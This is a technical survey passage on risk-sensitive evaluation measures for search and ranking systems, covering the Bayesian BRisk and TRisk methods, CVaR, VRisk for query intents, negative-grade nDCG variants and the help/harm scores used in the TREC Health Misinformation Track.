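When a company tests several candidates against its current system, each extra test adds another chance that noise will cause a false alarm. Benham, Carterette, Moffat and Culpepper proposed a Bayesian method for this problem in 2020, called BRisk, and Benham's thesis develops it. BRisk treats each score as the sum of a system effect, a topic effect and noise. It estimates all the effects together and pulls each system's estimate toward the average of all systems, which makes extreme results less likely to arise by chance. The model can also include older runs on the same topics, which provide more information about systems and topics.

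BRisk applies the penalty before fitting the model. Suppose the current system scores 0.4 on a topic, a candidate scores 0.1, and losses count three times. The candidate's score already reflects the 0.3 loss once, so BRisk subtracts it twice more, giving 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.5. The current system's scores don't change. BRisk therefore uses many systems as background but still measures losses against one baseline.

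Benham compared a standard ranking method with four candidates on three news collections, using between 51 and 79 older runs as background. At a loss weight of 5, TRisk was below −2 or above 2 in eight of the twelve comparisons. After adjusting for the number of tests, the corrected bootstrap found three significant differences. BRisk found one, for a candidate that merged the three best TREC runs and had a mean average precision of 0.572 against 0.210. BRisk missed a risk that both other methods found on two collections.

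Some of TRisk's eight findings may be false alarms, since it did not adjust for repeated tests. But Benham concludes that BRisk is weaker than expected. The penalty spreads out the candidates' scores, and because the model estimates all systems together, the current system's estimate also becomes less certain. Benham's later version first models the original scores, then uses the model to simulate new scores and applies the penalty only to those. It appears to detect more differences while keeping the protection against false alarms.

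### Training rankers on risk

A developer can also use these scores as a target for training. In 2014, Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis used TRisk to find the topics that each carry a significant risk, so that training with LambdaMART, a widely used method for ranking models, could be concentrated on them. In 2016, Dinçer and colleagues put GeoRisk into the training objective and reported that the resulting rankers were effective and risk-averse on a dataset of 10,000 topics.

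Neural networks are harder to train this way because they learn through many small adjustments, each of which has to slightly change the objective, whereas a ranking metric changes only when two items swap places. *Risk-Sensitive Deep Neural Learning to Rank* (2022) avoids this problem with a family of training objectives called RiskLoss, which replace nDCG in the risk formula with a smooth measure of how well the predicted order of documents agrees with the true order. Its baselines are versions of the same network with different units randomly switched off, so developers don't need to run other search systems during training.

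In tests on three public web-search datasets, RiskLoss improved nDCG by 8% and GeoRisk by around 5% when combined with a leading neural ranker. It cut losses against the best baselines by 28%, and it beat the best earlier risk-sensitive method without a neural network by up to 13.3%. Because nDCG also rose, the gain in GeoRisk doesn't by itself show that the ranker performed more evenly across queries. The 28% cut in losses is more direct evidence, but a company can't use it to judge how the ranker would compare with its current system unless that system is one of the baselines.

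A risk-sensitive objective doesn't guarantee a safe result on new queries. The University of Glasgow trained its 2014 run uogTrDwsts with such an objective and named Terrier as its baseline. In TREC's results, the run scored −0.269 against Terrier on ERR@20 at α = 5, worse than the −0.121 it scored against the other official baseline.

### Do equal differences mean equal amounts of quality?

URisk, TRisk and the training objectives built on them all add up differences between scores. That makes sense only on an interval scale, where a difference of 0.10 stands for the same amount of quality everywhere, as a difference of ten degrees does for temperature. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) argues that most popular search metrics, including nDCG and average precision, are not interval scales. If so, on a strict view of measurement, researchers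 shouldn't compute means or standard deviations from these metrics or run t tests on them.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Suppose a new system moves that result from position 1 to position 2 on one query, and from position 10 to position 2 on another. The loss is 0.50 and the win is 0.40, so URisk is negative even at α = 0. If we count positions instead, the loss is 1 and the win is 8, so URisk stays positive until α reaches 7. Both measures put the possible results in the same order, so the difference comes only from how far apart they space them.

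Ferrante and colleagues propose replacing each score with its rank among the values the metric can take, which makes the steps between values equal. Doing this for several metrics on TREC collections changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly. Some significant differences disappeared and new ones appeared. They note that averaging over topics can also be problematic because topics differ in how many relevant documents they have.

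Alistair Moffat replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) that metrics should not be required to have equal steps between possible rankings. In his view, a metric assigns each ranking a number for its usefulness to a user, and usefulness can have unequal steps. Losing the top result may hurt a user more than having a result drop from ninth to tenth place. He considers the numbers valid if there is an outside reason for choosing them, such as a model of how people read a results page. Converting them to equal steps would discard that information.

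Moffat seems right about what a metric is for. The 25% figure shows that the spacing affects the conclusions, but not which spacing is correct. But his defense requires evidence that the chosen numbers match what users gain and lose. Risk scores depend on this evidence more than a plain mean does, because α multiplies whatever the metric treats as a loss. In the reciprocal-rank example, changing the spacing moves the α at which wins and losses balance from just below zero to 7, so the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of penalty.

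## How do you score the worst cases without a baseline?

A new shopping agent may have no predecessor to use as a baseline. Even when a baseline exists, an unusual one can reverse the ranking of two systems. An evaluator can avoid both problems by using only a system's own scores and giving the low ones more influence. A geometric mean does this by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Mean-variance scoring subtracts a penalty for uneven results from the average. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, averages only the lowest-scoring fraction of cases.

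The table applies all three to systems A and B and to two altered versions of B, one with its worst score lowered from 0.10 to 0.02 and the other with its best score raised from 0.80 to 1.00.

| Measure | A | B | B, query 5 at 0.02 | B, query 1 at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
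| CVaR, worst two of five | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

All three rank A above B, but the geometric mean drops most when the worst score gets worse, and the variance penalty lowers B's score when B's best result improves.

### The geometric mean

To get a geometric mean, multiply the $n$ scores together and take the $n$th root. Beitzel, Jensen and Frieder (2009), in *GMAP*, note that averaging the logarithms of the scores gives the same result:

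$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_i\right)$$

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally, so raising B's score on query 5 from 0.10 to 0.20 helps as much as raising its score on query 3 from 0.40 to 0.80. *On GMAP* (Robertson, 2006) gives this emphasis on low scores as the measure's purpose. But a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, which no user would notice, helps just as much.

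TREC introduced geometric mean average precision in its 2004 Robust Track. The 2005 track made it the main measure, for 50 topics that had proved difficult on another collection (Voorhees, 2006, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track*). It could rank runs differently from ordinary mean average precision. In NIST's *Robust track results*, a run from Queens College has a slightly lower mean average precision than one from RMIT University (0.2228 against 0.2239) but a higher geometric mean (0.1208 against 0.1166). A single topic out of the 50 could account for that whole lead if the Queens College run scored six times as high on it, say 0.006 against 0.001.

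A score of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other results are. The standard TREC scoring program, trec_eval, avoids this by replacing any average precision below 0.00001 with 0.00001, according to NIST's documentation. If B scored zero on query 5, its geometric mean would be 0.06 with this floor but 0.16 with a floor of 0.001. For one system in a biomedical search challenge, BioASQ's *Oracle* lists a mean average precision of 0.0892 and a geometric mean of 0.0005. A gap that wide suggests that the system scored at or near zero on many questions, in which case the floor can largely determine the geometric mean.

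By default, trec_eval can also hide complete failures, because it leaves a query out of the average if the system returned nothing for it. An evaluator who cares about worst cases has to turn on the option that counts such queries as zero.

### Subtracting the variance

Mean-variance scoring comes from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, which advises investors to weigh the expected return of a set of stocks against the variance of that return. Wang and Zhu, in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval* (2009), applied it to search by treating a ranked list as a portfolio of documents. Their system chooses the list that maximizes

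$$E[R] - b\,\text{Var}(R)$$

where $R$ is the total relevance of the list, with more weight on the top positions, and $b$ sets the aversion to risk. The variance here describes the system's uncertainty about one list, not the spread of its scores over queries.

The method works through the list from the top. At each position, it scores a document by its expected relevance minus a penalty for the uncertainty of that estimate and for its correlation with the documents already chosen. Suppose the first result for "python" is about snakes. If the user meant the programming language, a second snake page would also be irrelevant. With a large enough $b$, the system puts a programming page second, even if its expected relevance is somewhat lower.

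Wang and Zhu found that the best $b$ depends on the goal. A positive $b$ improved reciprocal rank, which depends on finding one relevant document early, while a negative $b$, which favors similar documents, improved average precision over the whole list. With one common ranking method, tuning $b$ raised the number of topics with at least one relevant document in the top ten from 37 to 40, out of 50 hard topics from the Robust Track.

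An evaluator can use the same formula to compare systems by taking the mean and variance over queries, as in the table above. But the formula can also penalize B for improving. When B's score on query 1 rises to 1.00, its mean increases by 0.04 and its variance by 0.032, so at $b = 2$ its overall score falls by 0.024. Wang and Zhu acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring "downside risk" instead.

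### Averaging the worst share

CVaR scores the worst cases without a baseline. The evaluator picks a share β and averages the lowest β of the scores. With five queries and β = 40%, that means averaging the two lowest scores, which are 0.40 and 0.50 for A and 0.10 and 0.40 for B. If the share doesn't come to a whole number of cases, only a fraction of the last case counts.

| Worst share | A | B |
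|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A related measure, value at risk, is just the highest score in the worst share. For B at 40%, that is 0.40. If query 5 dropped to zero, value at risk would not change, but CVaR would fall to 0.20.

Search researchers had a similar goal before they borrowed the name from finance. In NIST's *Proceedings* (2004), a Queens College group describes one task of the Robust Track as improving results on the lowest-performing 25% of topics.

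CVaR needs no floor for zeros, never penalizes a good result, and doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. But it doesn't account for query difficulty, so it is more useful for comparing systems on the same queries than for grading one system. It also doesn't measure what existing users would lose. A does worse than the earlier uneven baseline on queries 1 and 2, yet its CVaR is still the higher of the two.

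### VRisk: the worst-served meanings of one query

A single query can also have worst cases. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal. *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, by Rikiya Takehi, Fernando Diaz and Tetsuya Sakai, applies CVaR to these intents.

Suppose 51% of users mean the car and 49% the animal, and the list has room for two pages. Each page is fully relevant to one intent and useless for the other. Two car pages have an average relevance of 0.51, while one page of each kind has 0.50, so a ranker that maximizes the average leaves 49% of users with nothing. Many diversity metrics score the list for each intent and weight the results by the intents' probabilities. For measures that add up relevance over the list, this equals the ordinary average, because it makes no difference whether relevance is averaged over intents or pages first.

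VRisk starts from a loss for each intent $c$. The loss $\ell(c)$ is the quality of the best possible list for that intent minus the quality of the actual list, or zero if the actual list is good enough. An evaluator can replace the best possible list with a baseline or a minimum standard. VRisk is then the average loss over the worst-served share β of users:

$$\text{VRisk}_\beta = \min_{\zeta}\left[\zeta + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{c}\Pr(c)\,\max\big(0,\ \ell(c)-\zeta\big)\right]$$

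The value of ζ that minimizes the expression is the loss at which the worst share begins. If the worst intent has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of 1.0, and the next-worst is much more common and has a loss of 0.5, VRisk at β = 0.10 is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. VRisk measures losses, so lower is better. For "jaguar", VRisk at β = 0.10 is 1.0 for two car pages and 0.5 for the mixed list.

Takehi and colleagues chose to score the worst-served share of users, β, instead of the single worst intent because a ranker shouldn't sacrifice average quality for a meaning that one user in a million has in mind. But with six equally likely intents, each covers about 17% of users, so at the default β of 0.10 VRisk still measures only the worst intent.

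The ranking algorithm VRisker fills the list from the top. At each position it tries every remaining document and keeps the one that gives the lowest VRisk, using average relevance to break ties. For the query "jaguar", VRisk stays at 1.0 whether the first page is about cars or animals, so VRisker uses the tie-break and picks a car page. Adding an animal page next lowers VRisk to 0.5.

Finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* presents a theorem that VRisker achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in VRisk when the underlying metric adds up over documents. For nDCG, the stated guarantee is below 10% on a ten-item list.

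The theorem is wrong, as a small example shows. Take four intents, a, b, c and d, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Two pages serve a and b, two serve c and d, and a fifth serves a and c. The list has two places and β is 0.10. Any first page leaves some intent unserved, so VRisk stays at 1.0 and VRisker's tie-break picks the fifth page, which serves the most users. Any second page still leaves b or d unserved, so VRisk remains 1.0. A list with one page for a and b and one for c and d would have halved VRisk, so VRisker achieves none of the possible reduction. The same example is also a counterexample to the guarantee for nDCG. The proof wrongly evaluates the ideal list with the greedy list's ζ, which can overstate the ideal list's risk.

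The experiments give better support for the algorithm. They cover 95 queries from the Japanese NTCIR INTENT-2 collection, 50 from the 2012 TREC Web Track, and 42,902 users of the film site MovieLens, with each user treated as a query and each film genre as an intent. VRisker came close to the exact optimum on average over the three datasets. Compared with a plain ranking by relevance, at β = 0.05 it reduced the loss for the worst-served intents by 20–30% but lowered average quality by 3–5%. At β = 0.8 it reduced that loss by only 2–3%, with almost no drop in average quality. The headline result, a 33% reduction in risk for a 2% drop in average quality, is the best case and comes from lists of 25 on INTENT-2. Older diversification methods were mostly no safer than the plain ranking.

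A modest minimum standard lowered average quality less. When Takehi and colleagues required only that each intent get 20% of its best possible quality, VRisker met that standard for every intent while keeping average quality at or near the optimum. On the TREC and MovieLens data, it could do the same at 40%.

These gains depend on knowing how likely each intent is, though VRisker still had the lowest risk when the researchers added noise to the probabilities. VRisker also requires a measure of how relevant each document is to each intent. The experiments took this from existing judgments and ratings, but a live system would have to estimate it.

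### Stochastic dominance and later work on language models

The choice of β can change which system looks safer. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by comparing models at every β. One model has second-order stochastic dominance over another if its CVaR is at least as high at every β. Anyone who wants high scores and dislikes risk should then prefer the first model. First-order dominance is stricter because it requires a score at least as high at every percentile.

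System A has second-order dominance over B because its CVaR is at least as high as B's in every row of the table. It doesn't have first-order dominance because B's two best scores are higher than A's. Nitsure and colleagues point out that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can contradict dominance. For example, the version of B with a perfect score on query 1 dominates the original B, but its mean minus its standard deviation is lower (0.21 compared with 0.23).

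Often neither model dominates. The researchers then measure how much of the difference between the two curves goes against dominance, and rank models by their average result against all the others. They tested 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight quality measures into one score per answer. Flan-T5, an early Google model, ranked near the bottom by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard method that counts how often a model beats others, not by how much. These models are long out of date, but counting wins has the same problem with newer ones.

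Later work applies tail measures to agents and to training. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) assigns a loss to everything an agent does on the way to an answer, including breaches of privacy, and looks for the sequence of agents with the lowest value at risk or CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to follow different CVaR levels on request, and that model performed slightly worse than models trained separately for each level. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots the severity of risky steps against how rarely they occur. With four language models, an automatic risk scorer rated the rare, severe steps under its method well below those under competing methods.

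### How many cases a tail estimate needs

With 100 tasks, the worst 5% is five tasks. If one of them drops from 0.20 to zero, the mean falls by 0.002 and CVaR by 0.04.

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on 98% of tasks and zero on the other 2%. Its true CVaR at 5% is 0.48. A test of 100 tasks contains two zeros on average, but about one such test in seven contains none and gives a CVaR of 0.80. Another one in seven contains at least four and gives 0.16 or less. The mean changes little, from 0.80 with no zeros to 0.77 with four. With 2,000 tasks, the measured CVaR would fall between 0.38 and 0.58 about 95% of the time.

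Luck also biases the estimate downward. Even if an agent is equally good at every task, random variation makes some scores lower than others, and CVaR averages the lowest ones. Running the same tasks repeatedly helps separate bad luck from real weakness.

The geometric mean has an advantage here because it uses every score. Voorhees used the 250 topics from 2004 to check how stable different measures were. According to NIST's abstract, the geometric mean was more stable for the same number of topics than other measures that emphasize poor topics. A larger β also makes CVaR steadier, but it includes milder failures.

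Evaluators can also look for failures more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that even very rare harmful outputs will occur when people send a model billions of queries a day. It estimates their probability by sampling from a similar model that produces them more often, then correcting for the difference.

For agents, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that complete runs use most of the testing budget on steps that have little effect on the worst outcomes. Its method first samples all steps evenly in a pilot and uses the results to model how each step turns out. It then concentrates further tests on the steps whose uncertainty most affects CVaR, such as what happens after a tool returns a wrong value. It reserves part of the budget for sampling all steps evenly, in case the pilot missed a kind of failure.

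## How do you score a list that contains harmful items?

One way to make a system pay for bad items is to give it points for good ones and take points away for the rest. TREC did this in its filtering track, where a system read a stream of news stories and decided, as each one arrived, whether to send it to a user with a standing interest. Robertson and Soboroff, in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, describe that year's utility score:

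$$\text{utility} = 2 \times \text{relevant stories sent} - \text{irrelevant stories sent}$$

These point values also determine when the system should send a story. If a story has a probability $P$ of being relevant, sending it earns $2P - (1 - P)$ points on average, which is above zero only if $P$ is more than one third. If a bad story lost 10 points instead of 1, the system would have to be more than 83% sure that a story was relevant before sending it. Robertson and Soboroff point out that a filtering system therefore has to be designed around its measure, whereas a good ranking algorithm tends to do well on most measures.

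When scores are averaged across topics, one very bad topic can cancel out any number of good ones, because a topic's score has an upper limit but practically no lower one. Suppose ten topics have 10 relevant stories each, so a perfect result on a topic is worth 20 points. A system is perfect on nine topics, but on the tenth it sends only irrelevant stories, 180 of them. Its total is 180 − 180 = 0, so its average is the same as that of a system that never sends anything.

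TREC's solution was to divide each topic's utility by the highest possible utility for that topic, stop the result from falling below −0.5, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{scaled utility} = \frac{\max(u,\,-0.5) + 0.5}{1.5}$$

Here $u$ is the utility after the division. On the bad topic $u$ is −9, which the floor raises to −0.5, so the topic scores 0 and the system's mean is 0.90. A system that sends nothing scores 0.33 on every topic, which makes it a useful baseline. Robertson and Soboroff welcomed the finding that most systems that learned from feedback now beat that baseline.

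The floor is based on the assumption that users stop looking once the results get bad enough. This is reasonable for irrelevant news but much less so for dangerous advice, because someone who has already acted on one harmful recommendation gains little by ignoring the next. Once the score reaches the floor, further bad items also don't lower it. If a topic has 10 relevant stories, a system that sends 10 irrelevant stories and no relevant ones gets the same zero as one that sends 1,000 irrelevant stories.

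### Are harmful results worse than none?

The filtering utility penalizes a dull story as much as a dangerous one. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, give a reason to distinguish the two. Their participants had to decide whether medical treatments work, and those who used search results biased toward incorrect information made more wrong decisions than those who saw no search results.

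Later user research on advertisements in health search found similar but more complicated effects. People mostly skip ads that market a product directly, but these ads sometimes sway their decisions in its favor. Ads that argue that a treatment works change how effective people think it is, and can backfire when they contrast sharply with the other results.

If showing no results scores zero, then a page of misleading results should score below zero. The experiment doesn't show how far below. It compared whole pages of results, so we can't use it to determine how many points to deduct for a single harmful item in third place.

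### Negative grades in nDCG

In the Web Track, Collins-Thompson and colleagues scored junk pages as 0 instead of −2. Safety-penalized nDCG, a recent measure for agents, similarly gives an unsafe item no credit but subtracts nothing for it. Keeping the −2 doesn't work well because nDCG divides by the sum for the ideal list, which negative grades can make tiny, zero or negative.

The table shows four queries, each with three items, all of which the system has to rank. It uses the same position discounts as the first section.

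| Grades of the three items | Sum, best order | Sum, worst order | nDCG of the worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 3.63 | 2.13 | 0.59 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.37 | −1.63 | −4.42 |
| 1, 0, −2 | 0.00 | −1.50 | undefined |
| 1, −2, −2 | −1.26 | −2.76 | 2.19 |

The first query has no harmful items, and nDCG behaves normally. On the second, the ideal sum is so small that a bad order scores −4.42, so this one query could cancel four perfect ones, as in the filtering track. The third query has an ideal sum of zero. Programs commonly set nDCG to 0 when this happens, so the best and worst orders get the same score. On the fourth, dividing one negative number by another reverses the scale, and the worst order scores higher than the best, which scores 1.

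Ideal sums below zero are rare in web search because a large collection has enough harmless pages to fill the ideal list. A shop that sorts a product's three reviews has no other harmless items to draw from, and neither does an agent that must rank the same ten stocks at every step.

Gienapp and colleagues proposed a repair in 2020 that measures where a list falls between the worst and best possible orders. Carmel, Cohen and colleagues, in *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents*, give the formula:

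$$\text{nDCG}_{\min} = \frac{\text{DCG} - W}{I - W}$$

DCG is the discounted sum for the system's list, $I$ is the sum for the best order and $W$ is the sum for the worst. On the third query in the table, $I$ is 0 and $W$ is −1.50. A list with grades in the order 0, 1, −2 has a sum of −0.37 and scores 0.75, while the order −2, 1, 0 scores 0.09. Even if no item has a negative grade, the score differs from ordinary nDCG whenever the worst order has a sum above zero, so scores from the two metrics aren't directly comparable.

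### When the system may leave items out

The repair fails if a system can drop items, as it should with harmful ones. Carmel and colleagues prove this with two items, graded 2 and −1. Returning both gives a sum of 1.37 in the best order and 0.26 in the worst. Returning only the good item gives 2, above the supposed maximum, and returning only the harmful one gives −1, below the supposed minimum.

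Their own version, nDCGf, changes the two limits so that the best list contains only items with grades of zero or more, and the worst contains only items with grades of zero or less.

| What the system returns | Sum | nDCGmin | nDCGf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good item only | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Good item, then harmful | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Harmful item, then good | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.33 |
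| Harmful item only | −1.00 | −1.14 | 0.00 |

nDCGf has two further advantages. With no harmful items around, it equals ordinary nDCG. And it can score a single decision. If the only available item is harmful, an empty answer gets 1 and showing the item gets 0, while nDCGmin gives 0 to both. That matters for an agent that chooses between taking one action and doing nothing.

Whether an empty answer scores higher than a mixed list depends on the negative grade given to harmful items. At −1, even the mixed list with the harmful item on top scores 0.42, compared with 0.33 for an empty answer. At −10, the grade Carmel and colleagues used in their experiments, an empty answer scores 0.83 and the better of the two mixed lists scores 0.47.

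The measures were tested on 6.4 million product reviews, 21% of them spam, and on 61,000 answers to customers' questions, a quarter of them unacceptable. About one question in six had no good answer. When a model ranked and filtered these items, nDCGmin of the top three fell outside the range 0 to 1 for 15.3% of products and 6.7% of questions.

Carmel and colleagues also rescored TREC Web Track runs from 2010 to 2014, with junk graded −10. Both repaired measures gave more consistent results across samples of topics than nDCG with negative grades, and distinguished more pairs of systems. nDCGf was the more reliable of the two, meaning that more of the variation in its scores came from real differences between runs. The test is somewhat artificial, because the runs were not designed to remove junk and every judged page missing from a run was counted as filtered out. When only the top 50 or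 fewer results were scored, nDCGmin always stayed within its range. The choice of repair therefore hardly matters for an ordinary page of web results, but it does matter for a short list of candidates.

*AssayBench* (2026), a biology benchmark on which language models and agents rank genes, fixes the problem differently. It keeps negative grades in the system's sum but replaces them with zeros in the ideal list. On the fourth query of the earlier table, the ideal sum would be 1, so the best order would score −1.26 and the worst −2.76. The best order now scores higher than the worst, but scores can fall far below zero. *AssayBench* therefore adjusts the result so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one 1, and raises anything lower to 0. This is another floor with the same drawback, since a list slightly worse than random gets the same score as one that is much worse.

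Scaling a score between the best and worst order has a cost of its own, because it forgives harm that no ordering could have avoided. An example comes from Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*. They wanted to measure how well a language model moves harmful videos to the end of a feed, regardless of how many there are. Their score, EWN, gives the first position a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, adds up the weights of the harmless videos, and scales the total between the worst and best orders. In a feed of five with harmful videos in second and fifth place, the total is 0.69. The best order would give 0.88 and the worst 0.22, so EWN is 0.71. (The formula as printed subtracts the right minimum only if half the videos are harmful. Here it would give a perfect order 1.19.)

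A feed with nine harmful videos and one harmless one gets a perfect EWN if the harmless one comes first. That score is fair to the program that sorted the feed, which couldn't delete anything, but it is a poor measure of what the user sees. Oak and colleagues also report the share of the feed a user has gone through on reaching the first, second or third harmful video. In the feed of five, this share is 0.4 for the first harmful video and 1.0 for the second. These shares aren't compared with the best possible order, so they stay low when nearly all the videos are harmful.

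### A helpful ideal and a harmful one

All the versions of nDCG above require a number for how bad each item is. It is hard to say whether false medical advice should get −2 or −10, but easier to say which of two pages is worse. TREC's Health Misinformation Track, which ran from 2019 to 2022, based its scores on such preferences.

The TREC Health Misinformation Track began as the Decision Track. In 2020 it used news articles from January to April of that year and topics about COVID-19. Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, describe the track's two tasks as mirror images. In one, a system had to rank helpful documents above harmful ones, and in the other it had to find all the harmful ones.

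By 2021 the collection was a billion web pages. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, give "Should I apply ice to a burn?" as an example of a topic. The organizers had looked up the answer in a credible source (no, in this case). Assessors, who were told not to consult that answer, judged whether each page was useful, whether it supported the treatment and how credible it was. From these judgments the organizers derived 16 levels of preference:

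| Level | Kind of page |
|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | Useful and correct |
| 1 to 6 | Useful, but takes no side |
| 0 | Not useful |
| −1 | Incorrect, low credibility |
| −2 | Incorrect, good credibility |
| −3 | Incorrect, excellent credibility |

Within the two positive bands, a more credible page ranks above a more useful one. Below zero, more credible pages rank lower, presumably because people are more likely to believe a false claim on a trustworthy-looking site. Clarke and colleagues warn against using these levels in nDCG. The levels only give an order, so a page at level 12 isn't twelve times as good as a page at level 1.

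Instead, the track used a measure called compatibility. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, define it as the similarity between a system's list and an ideal list. They developed it because grades often fail to separate good answers. In an earlier TREC track, assessors had given 55 passages the top grade for one question about foods high in iron, although some were clearly better when compared side by side. If several items tie in the ideal list, compatibility puts them in whichever order best matches the system's list, so the order in which a system ranks tied items doesn't lower its score.

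The similarity is rank-biased overlap, or RBO. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) explains why search needs a special measure here: early results matter more than late ones, an item may appear in only one of the two lists, and users may stop reading at any point. RBO compares the top items of both lists at every depth:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{\text{number of items shared by the two top-}i\text{ lists}}{i}$$

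The setting $p$, between 0 and 1, can be read as the chance that a user who has looked at one item goes on to the next. A low $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few positions.

The track computed compatibility twice for each run. The first score used an ideal list of the pages graded above zero, ordered from best to worst. The second used the pages graded below zero, starting with the most harmful. A good run scores high against the helpful list and low against the harmful one.

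Suppose the helpful ideal ranking is H1, H2, H3, the harmful ideal ranking is X1, X2, X3, and U is a useless page. The scores in the table are calculated with $p$ = 0.5 down to depth 3, then divided by the total weight so that a perfect match scores 1.

| System's list | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| H1, U, H2 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| H1, X1, H2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| X1, H1, H2 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
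| X3, H1, H2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

For the third list, the top one shares one item with the helpful ideal, the top two share one, and the top three share two. The help score is therefore (1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 2/3) / 1.75, or 0.81. The list with a useless page in second place has the same help score, so only the harm score distinguishes the two lists.

The last row shows a weakness. Its list puts a harmful page first but gets a harm score close to zero, because it leaves out two pages that are even worse. The track had only three harmful levels, so ties probably often prevented this. If the three harmful pages were tied, this list would score 0.76. But the more finely an evaluator ranks harmful items, the more a system can benefit from showing the second or third worst.

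### What the track found

Seven groups submitted 71 runs in 2021, and the analysis covers 32 topics. The first four runs below are automatic. The people who produced the last two knew the correct answers.

| Run | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| baselineBM25, plain keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| mt5, reranked by a language model for relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| WatSAE-BM25, keyword search over selected sites | 0.164 | 0.123 |
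| all_use_sup_cre, separate models for usefulness, stance and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| WatSMC-Correct, people searching for correct pages | 0.264 | 0.055 |
| vera_mt5_0.5, reranked for relevance and the correct stance | 0.297 | 0.038 |

The language model in mt5 raised help by more than half, but it also raised harm slightly, because a page that wrongly recommends ice for burns is still very relevant to a question about ice and burns. Limiting the search to more credible sites, or modeling stance and credibility separately, lowered harm and still improved help a little. Of the 41 automatic runs, 19 matched the harmful list more closely than the helpful one, while none of the 30 manual runs did.

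A low harm score means little by itself. The automatic run watgoog had a harm score of 0.022, lower than any run in the table, but its help score was 0.006. It avoided most of the harmful pages but also missed nearly all of the helpful ones.

The large gap between mt5 and vera_mt5_0.5 suggests that the automatic systems mainly lacked the right answer. For vera_mt5_0.5, people reworded each question to agree with the correct answer, and a second model then moved pages up or down according to each page's stance. With that help, the run did better than people who searched for correct pages by hand, although they hadn't tried to put the most credible pages first.

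A year later, automatic systems had caught up with manual ones. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and colleagues report that the best run was automatic and scored 0.350 for help and 0.089 for harm, and that the organizers hadn't released the answers. A manual run from the University of Waterloo scored 0.287 for help and 0.140 for harm. In a separate task of predicting the answers, the group behind the best run also had the best automatic system, which used GPT-3 and got 86% of the questions right.

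The two years' scores aren't directly comparable because the topics and the judging changed. A plain keyword run scored 0.169 for help in 2022, up from 0.122, while its harm score was almost the same. The organizers also named help minus harm as the primary measure for 2022.

### Requirements for a combined measure

Before the track existed, *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists* (Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen, 2017) set out eight requirements for a measure that covers both qualities and proposed five measures to meet them. It defines an error as an item ranked directly below a less relevant or less credible one.

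NLRE and NGRE use only the positions of items. They compare the list with one ideal order by relevance and another by credibility, and measure how far neighboring items are out of order. NWCS works like nDCG, but the gain of each item is a weighted average of its relevance and credibility. CAM and WHAM score the whole list separately for relevance and credibility, then combine the two scores with a weighted mean, which is arithmetic for CAM and harmonic for WHAM.

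The entries for these five follow Lioma and colleagues. The nDCGf and compatibility columns apply the same requirements to the later designs, replacing low credibility with harm.

| Requirement | NLRE, NGRE | NWCS | CAM, WHAM | nDCGf | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger errors cost more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors near the top cost more | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes |
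| Larger gaps between item scores cost more | By rank only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low credibility costs more on a highly relevant item | Yes | No | Not always | Depends on grades | In 2022 |
| Works if all items score the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not without harmful items |
| Multiplying all item scores by a constant changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Measures credibility alone if relevance is equal, and the reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
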